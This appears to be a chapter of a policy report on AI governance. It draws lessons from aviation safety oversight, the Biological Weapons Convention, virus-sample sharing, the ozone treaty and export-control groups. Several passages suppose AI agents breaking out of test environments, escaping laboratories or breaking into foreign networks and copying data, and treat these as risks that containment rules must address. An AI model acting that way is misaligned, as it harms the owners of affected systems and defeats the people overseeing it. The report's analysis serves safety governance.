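The whole process often takes around two years. In the last step, a country that can't or won't comply "files a difference", which ICAO passes on to the other members. The country faces no penalty for this. The arrangement lets poor countries join before they can meet every standard, and it lets a foreign airline find out where local practice differs from the standard. It works badly when a government doesn't comply and doesn't file a difference.

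Mutual recognition gives the standards practical force. Under Article 33 of the Convention, if Kenya certifies that a Kenyan aircraft is airworthy and its pilots are competent, other countries must accept those certificates. Otherwise, an aircraft might need a new inspection in every country where it landed. But the duty applies only if Kenya's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. That condition later gave other governments grounds for turning airlines away.

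ICAO audits governments to see whether they can enforce the standards. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the auditors examine a country's laws, staff and inspection system, but do not inspect airlines or airports. ICAO (2025) reports that they had covered 187 countries, or 97 percent of its members, by January 2025. The worldwide average score reached 69 percent in 2025. ICAO found that the main weaknesses were in fixing known problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out inspections.

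That average should be read with some care because many of the scores are old. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports only 20 audit activities in 2025. At that pace, visiting one country at a time, ICAO would need more than nine years to reach all 187. The deputy director in charge of the audits says in the same newsletter that ICAO needs to consider time limits for old results. Even in aviation, the field that AI negotiators most often admire, auditors are finding problems much faster than governments are fixing them. The 2025 activities identified 2,862 shortcomings, while ICAO closed 985, some of which may date from earlier years.

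### Learning from crashes

Annex 13 to the Convention sets the rules for investigating accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can each send a representative, so American experts normally join the investigation when a Boeing crashes in Asia. The investigation's only purpose is to prevent another accident. It does not assign blame, which makes it easier for pilots and manufacturers to speak openly. Investigators should issue a preliminary report within 30 days and, if possible, a final one within a year.

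Many investigations miss that deadline. For accidents between 2019 and 2023, investigators finished 63 percent of reports on time worldwide but only 19 percent in Africa, according to figures from IATA, the airlines' trade association, cited in UBC's *Global airline safety improves in 2025 despite rise in fatalities*. ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* lists accident investigation among the weakest areas in its audits for those years, with an average score of 56 percent. A country that rarely has a crash may find it hard to justify paying for full-time investigators.

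The reports still provide a long public record of what went wrong, which AI developers lack. Airlines made about 38 million flights in 2025 and had 85 accidents, four of them fatal, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. Even with this much data, one year's deaths are a poor measure of whether flying is getting safer, and regulators learn more from the many accidents that kill nobody.

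### Landing rights as a penalty

For almost half a century after Chicago, nobody systematically checked whether governments followed the standards. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines flew, or wanted to fly, to the United States. In 1994 it reported that it had found two-thirds of the first group deficient. ICAO did not start its own audit programme until 1999.

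Most of the governments the FAA first examined could not enforce the standards they had signed, even though their own passengers benefited from them. For anyone who wants AI standards alone, this is the most discouraging fact in the aviation record. Many of these governments probably lacked money and trained inspectors more than goodwill, but an AI institute in a poor country would have the same problem.

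The FAA and the EU both apply ICAO's standards, but they restrict access differently. The FAA puts a country with inadequate oversight in Category 2. That country's airlines can't start new services to the United States, and any that already fly there come under closer surveillance. US airlines must also stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under shared flight numbers, as Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes. The EU goes further and bans airlines from its airspace.

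| Programme | What it judges | Recent result | What happens on failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICAO audits | Government oversight | Worldwide average of 69 percent in 2025 | ICAO reports the weakness but cannot force a repair |
| US assessments | Government oversight | 78 countries in Category 1 and five in Category 2 in 2024 | No new or expanded services to the United States |
| EU air safety list | Airlines and the governments that oversee them | 154 airlines banned in June 2026 | No flights to, from or over the EU |

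Of the 154 airlines on the EU's list of banned airlines, 126 are there because authorities in 16 countries oversee them poorly, according to Le360's *Air Express Algeria banned from European airspace over safety concerns* (2026). A well-run airline can lose its European routes because of a weak regulator at home. That is hard on the airline, but as a local business with political connections, it then has a reason to demand a better regulator.

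The EU's procedure also offers much of what America's allies wanted after the June order on Anthropic's models, including public criteria. Before a ban, the European Commission normally sends the airline the evidence, gives it at least ten working days to reply and offers it a hearing. It then publishes its reasons. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which 75 percent of Europeans trusted the EU to update the list without political or economic influence. The survey is less persuasive because it did not include people in the banned countries.

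### Did the penalties raise compliance?

Kyrgyzstan is a good example of the EU list influencing a regulator, though slowly. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban only in June 2026. As part of the effort to end the ban, the Kyrgyz authority suspended the certificates of five of the country's twelve airlines (ch-aviation, 2026). A regulator rarely does that without a strong reason, so the ban evidently mattered. Kazakhstan also reformed its oversight after a ban, but several other countries that were on the list in 2006 were still on it in 2019.

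European inspectors also check foreign aircraft on the ground and give each airline a score that rises with the number and seriousness of the faults they find. The average fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in early 2018. But a ban can lower the average without making any aircraft safer. If 90 airlines score 1 and ten score 8, the average is 1.7. If the EU then bans the worst ten, the average falls to 1, although no airline has improved. The ban still makes passengers in Europe safer, but not people who fly on the banned airlines elsewhere.

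American results have a similar weakness. In the early assessments, two-thirds of rated countries were in Category 2, the failing category. In 2024 the share was about 6 percent, or five of 83 countries, according to Broderick in *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program*. But the two groups contain different countries, and a government whose airlines have no business with the United States may never get a rating. Flight Safety Foundation quotes a speaker who claimed the programme "pulled more than 100 countries up", but he was describing a programme that "we have created", so he was not a neutral judge.

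Countries can improve after an audit without being banned. Nigeria was not under a country-wide EU ban, but its ICAO score rose from about 70 percent in 2023 to 91 percent in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Its authorities fixed many of the gaps the auditors had found. The possibility of a ban may also have helped, because Nigerian airlines want foreign routes.

The evidence suggests that the threat of losing access raised compliance, mainly in countries that had something to lose and enough money to respond. Some officials from banned countries told the Commission that a ban can make safety improvements harder to pay for, because it cuts an airline's income and raises its insurance costs. The EU now sends technical help to countries on the list. An AI regime with penalties would probably need to offer similar help, or the penalties would fall mostly on governments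 too poor to comply.

Before 2006, European countries banned airlines separately, and an airline banned by one country could sometimes fly to an airport just across the border. The common list of banned airlines closed that gap. Some proposals would shut uncertified countries or developers out of the AI market, and that threat would need similar agreement among the large markets.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

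Mutual recognition saves work because one authority relies on another's judgment. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of that judgment being wrong.

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and authorities elsewhere accepted its approval with limited checks of their own. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 a faulty reading set off the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another false reading set off the software on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

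The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees. A panel with experts from nine other aviation authorities, including China's, later found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Any country that accepted the certificate was therefore relying partly on Boeing.

Suppose an authority has a 10 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw in a design. If a second, equally good authority tests the design independently, the chance that both miss the flaw is 1 percent. If the second authority accepts the first one's certificate instead, the chance stays at 10 percent, however many other countries accept it too. In practice, the chance is between these two figures, because two authorities that read the same analysis from the same manufacturer are likely to overlook the same things.

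Annex 13 was only partly effective. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report within a month of the first crash, and it described the false sensor readings. Regulators still let the aircraft fly until the second crash, more than four months after the first. China grounded it on 11 March, the EU on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. Other governments could act without the FAA's permission because they controlled their own airspace. After Boeing changed the design, the EU's aviation agency examined the new design separately and approved it about two months after the FAA did.

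Britain would run a similar risk if it accepted an American test of an American model. Its AI Security Institute might save months of work. But if the American testers had relied on the developer's scaffolding or choice of tasks, Britain would inherit any mistakes that resulted. AI institutes could share test methods and still each run their own tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

### How far AI resembles aviation

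An aircraft that can't communicate with a foreign control tower can't safely land there, so airlines had a commercial reason to want common rules. Common rules also let manufacturers sell the same aircraft everywhere. A language model will work in a foreign country whether or not it meets that country's containment rules. Developers may want common ways for AI agents to identify themselves or make payments, but an agent could follow such a standard and still break out of a test environment. Developers also share an interest in avoiding accidents, but this gives them much less reason to comply with containment rules day to day.

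AI accidents are also easier to hide than plane crashes. A crashed airliner leaves wreckage, flight recorders and families, and the number of safe flights is public. When an AI agent enters a network it should not have entered, the developer's logs may be the only good record, and nobody counts the risky runs that ended well. Governments would have to gather for themselves much of the evidence that aviation regulators get from public events, so incident notification matters more for AI than the modest diplomatic language about it suggests.

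A more serious difference is that AI develops much faster than aircraft. The first 737 flew in 1967, and Boeing was still selling versions of it half a century later. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and had released three successors by November. ICAO might spend two years on one standard. In that time, at the doubling rate the UN panel estimated, the software tasks that agents can complete would become 11 to 64 times as long. A threshold set at a particular test score would be out of date before governments had finished commenting on it, but a rule that developers must cut an agent off from the internet during dangerous tests would last longer.

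The comparison is closer on the number of manufacturers. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and a few companies build the strongest AI models. Because there are so few developers, their home governments can do most of the testing, but those governments also depend on the companies for expertise, as the FAA did on Boeing. Withdrawing an open-weight model's certificate would do much less than grounding a 737 MAX, however, because anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

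Denying landing rights works as a penalty because an unsafe airline has to enter a country's airspace to endanger people there. Refusing it entry removes that danger, but banning a foreign laboratory's products does not keep out an AI agent that escapes from the laboratory. A market ban could still persuade a developer that wants foreign customers to improve its containment. It would have little effect on a laboratory that works for its own government and sells nothing abroad.

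### Trying it with AI

The US-China talks on AI survived the chip restrictions of November 2026, but they had produced no technical standard, so they did not test whether one would survive such a dispute. A better test would be for both governments to adopt one narrow rule, such as a containment procedure for cyber tests, and state publicly that it does not depend on access to models or chips. Outsiders could then check whether laboratories in both countries still followed the procedure a year after the next export restriction. If the laboratories stopped within weeks, separating standards from access, which worked at Chicago, would look much less useful for AI.

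AI institutes could also measure how dangerous mutual recognition would be. A developer would plant one known flaw in each of 20 models, and two institutes would look for the flaws without sharing results. Suppose each institute misses four. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should miss fewer than one flaw in common on average. If they miss the same four, a country that relied on both certificates would be no safer than a country that relied on just one of them.

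To learn whether standards need a penalty, governments could agree on a testing rule, send assessors to every participating country after two years, and publish the results before anyone restricts a market. The FAA's first assessments, in which two-thirds of countries fell short, offer a rough comparison. If the results were similar, some large markets could begin to refuse models from the countries that fell short, giving them notice and helping those that lacked staff. If compliance then rose only among countries that sold models to those markets, that would be good evidence that the penalty had caused it, while a similar rise everywhere would suggest that the assessors' reports or the help had been enough.

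## Will countries without access accept the rules? Biological weapons, virus samples and the ozone layer

Kyrgyzstan reformed its aviation authority because its airlines wanted European routes. A government with no frontier developers and no prospect of getting Mythos has much less to gain from an AI testing rule. People who put access first expect such a government to refuse the rule, or to sign it and then ignore it. The UN consultations, where governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, fit that expectation but don't test it. Biological weapons, virus samples and the ozone layer are better tests, because in each case richer countries wanted something from poorer ones, which had reason to ask what they would get in return.

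### A ban with a promise attached

Nearly every country has joined the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has been in force since 1975 and bans members from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. No inspectors check whether members comply. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

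Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention was meant partly for countries that had never wanted such weapons. Members commit to helping with the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. *BWC Article X* (Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, 2025) traces the wording to a 1971 draft from the Soviet bloc, which largely copied the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of the 48 diplomats and experts interviewed for the paper described a "grand bargain" in which countries give up biological weapons and get access to biology. Many interviewees from richer countries saw the Convention mainly as a security treaty. One expert argued that Article X was only supposed to stop the ban from hindering legitimate science.

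Little exchange has come through the Convention itself. Members can post requests and offers in a database, which held 76 requests and 30 offers when Shearer and colleagues checked it. None of their interviewees could name a partnership that had started there. The requests were mostly for equipment and laboratory capacity, while the offers tended to be for help with drafting laws and preventing proliferation. The database understates the help countries get, because governments run most joint projects through bilateral deals or bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO).

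Almost every country therefore accepted the ban in return for a vague promise. This counts against the simplest version of the access-first prediction, though countries with no plans to make biological weapons gave up little by accepting. The worst known violator was the Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty. It ran an enormous secret weapons programme for reasons other than a lack of access to biology.

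### The quarrel over export controls

The promise in Article X became harder to keep once governments began to restrict exports. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. Its members, now 42 countries and the EU, agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that need an export licence. Each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

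Cuba, Iran and Venezuela have long argued that sanctions and similar restrictions break Article X. Others object that the Australia Group does not publish its reasons for refusing a sale, so a laboratory can't contest the refusal or address the exporter's concern. America's allies made much the same complaint after the June order on Anthropic's models.

But the disagreement is narrower than the speeches suggest. Most of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed supported export controls, including some from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing countries. Several said that controls make sharing easier, because an exporter that trusts the buyer's safeguards is more willing to sell. Several also cited data showing very few export refusals related to sanctions. Those data leave out sales that companies were too nervous to attempt, so sanctions could harm the countries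 under them considerably more than the data indicate.

### Who ended the protocol talks?

In 1995 negotiators in Geneva began work on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Non-aligned countries wanted more help with biology in return. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) describes what four of them (China, India, Iran and Pakistan) proposed for exports.

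1. An exporting country would have to license a sale if the buyer's government gave assurances of peaceful use.
2. If the exporter still refused, a panel of independent experts would decide by majority vote, and its ruling would be binding.
3. Members would dissolve the Australia Group.

To win before the panel, the exporter might have had to reveal how its spies learned of a weapons programme. In 1999 the non-aligned countries also proposed letting visits to help laboratories replace random visits, which were meant to build confidence that nobody was cheating. If enough laboratories had asked for help in a given year, there would have been no random visits, and access would have directly weakened the control standard.

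The United States ended the talks on 25 July 2001. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), which the US negotiator Donald Mahley read out in Geneva, is mostly about objections other than export controls. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and Mahley argued that visits to a few of them would not catch a cheat but could expose company secrets and biodefence work. He also complained about delegations that still wanted export-control groups dissolved, and said the Convention was "a disarmament treaty, not a trade treaty".

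Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without the American statement, because some countries would have blocked any text until they got their way on exports. His account is openly hostile to the non-aligned countries, and *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, gives reason to doubt it. Over 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had just backed the chairman's compromise text as the basis for a final decision. Nobody can now say how many would have signed, though. According to the Acronym Institute, some diplomats suspected that others had endorsed the text to "score cheap points", knowing that the United States was about to reject it.

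Still, the access-first prediction is about countries that lack the technology, and the United States, which walked out, had more of it than any other country. American officials therefore have at least as much reason to worry that their own government will reject AI inspections as that poor countries will.

### A text that is almost agreed

Members of the BWC set up a working group in 2022 to try again. Its draft report would create a body to promote cooperation under Article X and another to advise on science, and negotiators have kept the two decisions closely matched. About half the text was agreed when the December 2025 session closed, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). By the end of August 2026, 93.5 percent was agreed, including passages that delegates had accepted only informally (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working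 Group*, 2026).

The remaining few percent are the hardest to agree on. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) calls transfer controls "deeply contested". In August, delegates agreed on a paragraph about restricting transfers by recalling what earlier conferences had said, but left one of its sub-paragraphs open. The final session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. The group works by consensus, and the parts agreed so far bind no country unless every country accepts the whole.

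The objections come from a few individual countries, not from poor countries as a bloc. CBW Events reports support from the vast majority of delegations and names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August, the United States also objected to letting the cooperation fund take money from donors that are not parties to the treaty, such as the EU, although every other delegation that spoke wanted more donors.

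Iran can block the report because it needs consensus, but doing so would not get Iran any equipment. The ban and the Australia Group would both continue. Some individual delegates have begun to ask openly whether a different forum would work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and has no equivalent of Article X. If talks moved there, countries that hold out for access could lose the forum where they have been asking for it.

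### Indonesia keeps its viruses

By 2007, more people had died of H5N1 bird flu in Indonesia than in any other country. Laboratories in WHO's influenza network needed samples from patients to track the virus and prepare vaccine strains, and countries sent these samples free of charge. Indonesia stopped sending them after its officials learned that an Australian company had made an experimental vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians would probably have had to wait behind richer buyers for that vaccine.

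The refusal was dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians, because a vaccine based on older viruses from elsewhere might have protected them poorly. But it got other governments to negotiate. In May 2011, WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which put the sharing of viruses and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing".

A vaccine company that wants samples from the network signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list of six. It can, for example, donate at least 10 percent of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at affordable prices, or license its technology to makers in developing countries. WHO can negotiate these percentages within a range of 5 to 20. Companies that use the network also contribute money every year. Their combined annual contribution was originally $28 million,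 half of the network's running costs.

This is the best case for the access-first position, because Indonesia refused to follow a practice that gave it nothing and got a better deal. It is weaker evidence that the deal made countries share samples. The New York Times reported in 2018 that China had withheld samples of another bird flu, H7N9, from American laboratories for more than a year. Rich countries also bought up most of the early vaccine in the 2009 flu pandemic, which came during the talks, and that embarrassment may have influenced negotiators as much as Indonesia did. The companies have not yet had to deliver vaccine in an influenza pandemic.

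### A fifth of the vaccine

The 2011 deal covers only influenza. After Covid-19, governments tried to write a similar one for other dangerous pathogens, and WHO reports that its members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10 percent of their production and provide the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. If they made a billion doses, WHO would get 200 million, at least 100 million of them free. A 20 percent share is far below poorer countries' share of the world's population, but much better than waiting until richer countries have been supplied.

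None of this has started, because countries can't sign the agreement until they adopt an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and 60 of them must then ratify it. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish the annex (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). The African countries want each country or region to keep its own samples and data, and to give companies access only after they sign a contract. The EU would build on existing laboratories and databases, with several kinds of access. More than 80 countries have proposed standard contracts that bind users from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries reply that heavy obligations at the research stage would slow the work and tempt companies to bypass the system.

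Negotiators met again from 2 to 13 November 2026 and still had no annex at the end. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new goal.

The poorer countries' bargaining position has also weakened since 2007. In January 2020 companies began to design Covid-19 vaccines from a genetic sequence that Chinese scientists had put online, before they had a sample of the virus. If companies can download the sequence, a country that withholds virus samples has much less to trade. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Pakistan's reply that "availability somewhere" is not the same as timely, lawful and traceable access. Pakistan is right about the first days of an outbreak, when only the affected country has the virus. Once somebody has published the sequence, its argument depends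 mostly on companies' fear of lawsuits.

### Paying for the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used as coolants in refrigerators, damaged the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required countries to cut them, but China and India did not join at first. They used few CFCs but expected to build many refrigerators.

Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer without poorer ones. Suppose poorer countries account for 15 out of 100 units of pollution, and rich countries stop polluting completely. If the poorer countries' pollution grows by 10 percent a year, the total will return to about 100 units in 20 years.

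The 1987 treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. In 1990 the members added a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. It had a budget of $160 million for its first three years, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the donors can't set the terms alone.

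Countries that stayed out also faced a penalty. Members stopped trading CFCs with non-members and planned to refuse their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join, but it cut its CFC use to protect its exports. Members also considered banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, and in 1993 decided this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues propose a ban on goods whose makers used uncertified AI, which would have the same problem.

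The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties, which have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Under the Kigali Amendment of 2016, they are also cutting hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets and that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023. The protocol's fund had approved first-stage plans in 91 countries for $174.5 million, or only about $1.9 million each.

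Compliance is not perfect. Scientists still measure more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, in the air than countries report emitting.

Donors may also be becoming less willing to contribute. In Kigali in November 2026, the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the expert panel estimated poorer countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the package covers 41 to 57 percent of that. Many delegates said it was too little, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate, and the large unspent sum suggests that a lack of money was not the only thing delaying projects.

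### Or were the substitutes just cheap?

A sceptic can explain the ozone success without the fund. Only a few companies made most of the CFCs and they could sell the replacements, while some electronics makers found they could clean circuit boards with little more than water. American officials calculated in the 1980s that the benefits of cutting CFCs would exceed the costs for the United States even if it acted alone, because the cuts would prevent so many skin cancers. On this view, governments gave up CFCs because they lost little by doing so, as was the case with biological weapons.

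This explains the rich countries' behaviour well, but not why China and India waited for the fund, since a substitute that cost nothing extra would have needed no subsidy. They might have joined a few years later anyway to avoid the trade limits, which arrived at about the same time as the fund.

Cheap substitutes probably also made the fund possible. If poorer countries had to replace 100,000 tonnes of CFCs at an extra cost of $2 a kilogram, donors could cover the full cost for $200 million. At $50 a kilogram, it would be $5 billion, and donors might well have refused. So a benefit can win over reluctant countries when the rule is fairly cheap to follow, but donors are unlikely to pay countries to accept a very expensive one.

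AI rules also differ in how much they cost to follow. Containing an agent during a test is cheap, but a country that holds back its strongest model has no cheap substitute for it unless somebody finds a way to make an equally capable model safe. A fund the size of the ozone fund could pay for testing laboratories in a hundred countries, but it couldn't pay a serious competitor enough to hold its strongest model back.

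### What the excluded have to bargain with

Poorer countries did best when others needed something that only they could supply or prevent.

| Case | What they held | Could others manage without it? | What they got |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Consent, under a consensus rule | Yes; the ban and export controls continued | A vague promise, and perhaps a cooperation body |
| Influenza samples | The virus itself | Not in 2007; more easily now | Promised vaccine, and money each year |
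| Ozone | Future pollution | No | A ten-year delay and a fund |

In AI, the closest equivalent to future pollution is the prospect of an unsafe frontier laboratory. Few countries can plausibly threaten to build one, and Kenya isn't among them, so most governments need another source of bargaining power.

A large group of countries could close their markets to models whose developers won't share the benefits. This threat would have some effect for ordinary products like Fable 5, because developers want the customers. It would have almost none for Mythos, because countries can't credibly threaten to refuse a model they urgently want. The EU or India might be able to make this threat effectively alone, but a small, poor country would need many partners, each of which could do better by making its own deal.

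*Data.* Developers have already copied much of the public internet, and a country can't take its web pages back. It can still withhold hospital records, or recordings in languages with few speakers online, but these would do more to improve a model for that country's own people than to improve the model's general ability. As with virus sequences, the country loses its bargaining power once others have the data.

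*Minerals.* Chile mines about a quarter of the world's copper, which data centres need. A Chilean export embargo would hurt Chile long before it stopped a data centre. China has more leverage because it refines nearly all the world's gallium and most of its rare earths. After China tightened export controls on rare earths in October 2025, the United States soon agreed to a truce in which both sides suspended restrictions. But China is a frontier AI power, so its success is weak evidence that Chile could do the same.

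A US-China agreement would seem more legitimate if a hundred more countries signed it, and those countries can demand something in return. China might agree to that because it is recruiting members for its World AI Cooperation Organization, but the current US administration probably wouldn't, because it rejects global governance outright. The biological weapons talks suggest that other countries' consent gives them little leverage when the powerful countries can carry on without an agreement.

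Rival suppliers give most countries without access their greatest bargaining power. A government that dislikes the American terms can ignore them and download a Chinese open-weight model. The ozone treaty's trade limits worked partly because nearly all the big CFC producers had joined, so a country that stayed out had few places to buy CFCs. An AI agreement without China would leave out the largest source of free models. Including China could remove that alternative, at least for models that developers had not yet released.

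A country without access could also bargain with evidence of an AI incident, much as Indonesia did with its virus samples. When an AI agent breaks into a ministry's network, the ministry has evidence that the developer may lack: which machines the agent reached, what it copied and which defences failed. Other countries need that evidence quickly, and nobody can download it. The government could offer prompt reports in return for help repairing its systems or vetted use of a restricted model. Like a virus sample, the evidence loses value as other victims appear, and withholding it leaves the country itself exposed too. But any country with a network can end up with such evidence, even if it has no chips, minerals or large market.

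### Evidence worth collecting

The virus talks may soon provide an unusually good test of whether benefits make countries share samples faster. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO* that negotiators have yet to decide whether the new annex will cover influenza. If they leave it out and the annex takes effect, the terms for sharing flu viruses would stay the same while those for other dangerous pathogens changed. WHO could then record how many days each country takes to share each kind. If countries started sharing the other pathogens faster but took as long as before to share flu viruses, the new benefits would be the most likely reason.

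The shortfall in the ozone fund will force officials to postpone some projects. They could then check whether the countries that had to wait missed their HFC targets, and in which industries. If those countries met the targets without help wherever substitutes were cheap and missed them elsewhere, the sceptic would be mostly right about the fund.

With AI, researchers could use incident reports to test whether offering benefits makes governments more likely to follow a reporting rule. A developer whose agent has entered foreign networks can often tell from its logs which countries were affected, and it could give that list in confidence to an independent body. The body would count how many of those governments reported the break-in when the agreement offered them nothing, and how many did so after it began to offer free repairs. These counts would be better evidence than signatures, because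 a government can sign a reporting rule to be polite.

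## How long can access be withheld? Export-control groups and open-weight models

The bargaining value of access to a restricted American model depends on how long other countries would have to wait for an equally good open-weight model. A government has a strong reason to accept burdensome safety rules in return for access if the wait is ten years, but little reason if it is three months. Since the start of the Cold War, exporting countries have tried to lengthen such waits for other technologies by forming groups, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, whose members restrict the same goods. Some of these groups held back machines and rocket engines for years.

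### From CoCom to Wassenaar

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty. Its members kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and changed them only by consensus. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the East needed approval from all the others, so no member could openly make a sale that another had given up.

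CoCom's members shared an adversary, and any of them could veto a proposed export, but each government policed its own companies. In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, shipped the Soviet Union four large milling machines that could cut submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state arms company, supplied the computer controls. The export paperwork described simpler machines. When an employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom in 1985, Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the case became a scandal only in 1987. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

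CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 with Russia as a member and now has 42 members, not including China. Members still agree by consensus on the lists of controlled items, but each decides for itself whether to allow a sale. If Germany refuses to allow the sale of a machine, Italy can still allow it, though Italy is supposed to tell the other members if the machine is one of the more sensitive items.

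The consensus rule has also made the lists hard to update. Even after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia could block new controls on goods its army wanted. By 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and others were writing matching controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment into national law, outside the arrangement. CoCom worked better because its members feared the same country and made most of the goods that country wanted.

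### Giving up missiles to join the club

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. They normally refuse to export complete rockets or drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. In the 1990s the United States generally expected new members to give up such missiles.

Argentina cancelled its Condor II missile, which Egypt and Iraq had helped to fund, and joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1993. Argentina was also short of money and wanted better relations with Washington, so membership was only part of what it gained. South Africa gave up a space rocket that could have doubled as a ballistic missile, and joined in 1995. Brazil joined without giving up its space rocket.

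India's experience shows how long suppliers could hold back a difficult technology. India had arranged to buy cryogenic rocket engines from Russia, along with the knowledge to build them. In 1993, under American pressure and with the prospect of more space business with the United States, Russia agreed to sell only finished engines. India first successfully flew one of its own in January 2014. It would have needed some years even with Russian help, but the refusal probably caused a large part of the two-decade wait.

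The regime did much less to stop countries that could buy from non-members. North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan, among others.

### A control that got in defenders' way

By 2013, European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. That December, Wassenaar's members added to their lists the tools for building, delivering and running "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. They also listed the technical knowledge needed to develop it.

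Defenders use the same knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small attack program to prove the flaw is real, then sends it to the software's maker, who may be abroad. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security companies objected that they might need a licence to discuss a flaw with their own foreign staff. HP pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan that year because of legal uncertainty. The United States shelved its draft and went back to Wassenaar, whose members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response in December 2017.

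Meanwhile, Italy gave Hacking Team, one of the spyware companies that had prompted the rule, a broad export licence in 2015 and revoked it a year later. So for a while, the rule worried researchers trying to fix software more than it restrained Hacking Team.

Correcting the rule took four years. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, a similarly blunt control, lasted less than three weeks. But if a government took four years to correct a rule that kept defenders from using a frontier model, attackers would probably have an equally good model for most of that time.

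### Three months or seven?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that scores models from different years on one scale. The lag is the time between the release of the first publicly available closed model to reach a given score and the release of an open-weight model with that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

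On 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, the lag was only 64 days. The other 29 days passed before Raschka made his calculation. A lag of this kind grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, and then it drops, so two people who use the same method on different dates can get quite different answers.

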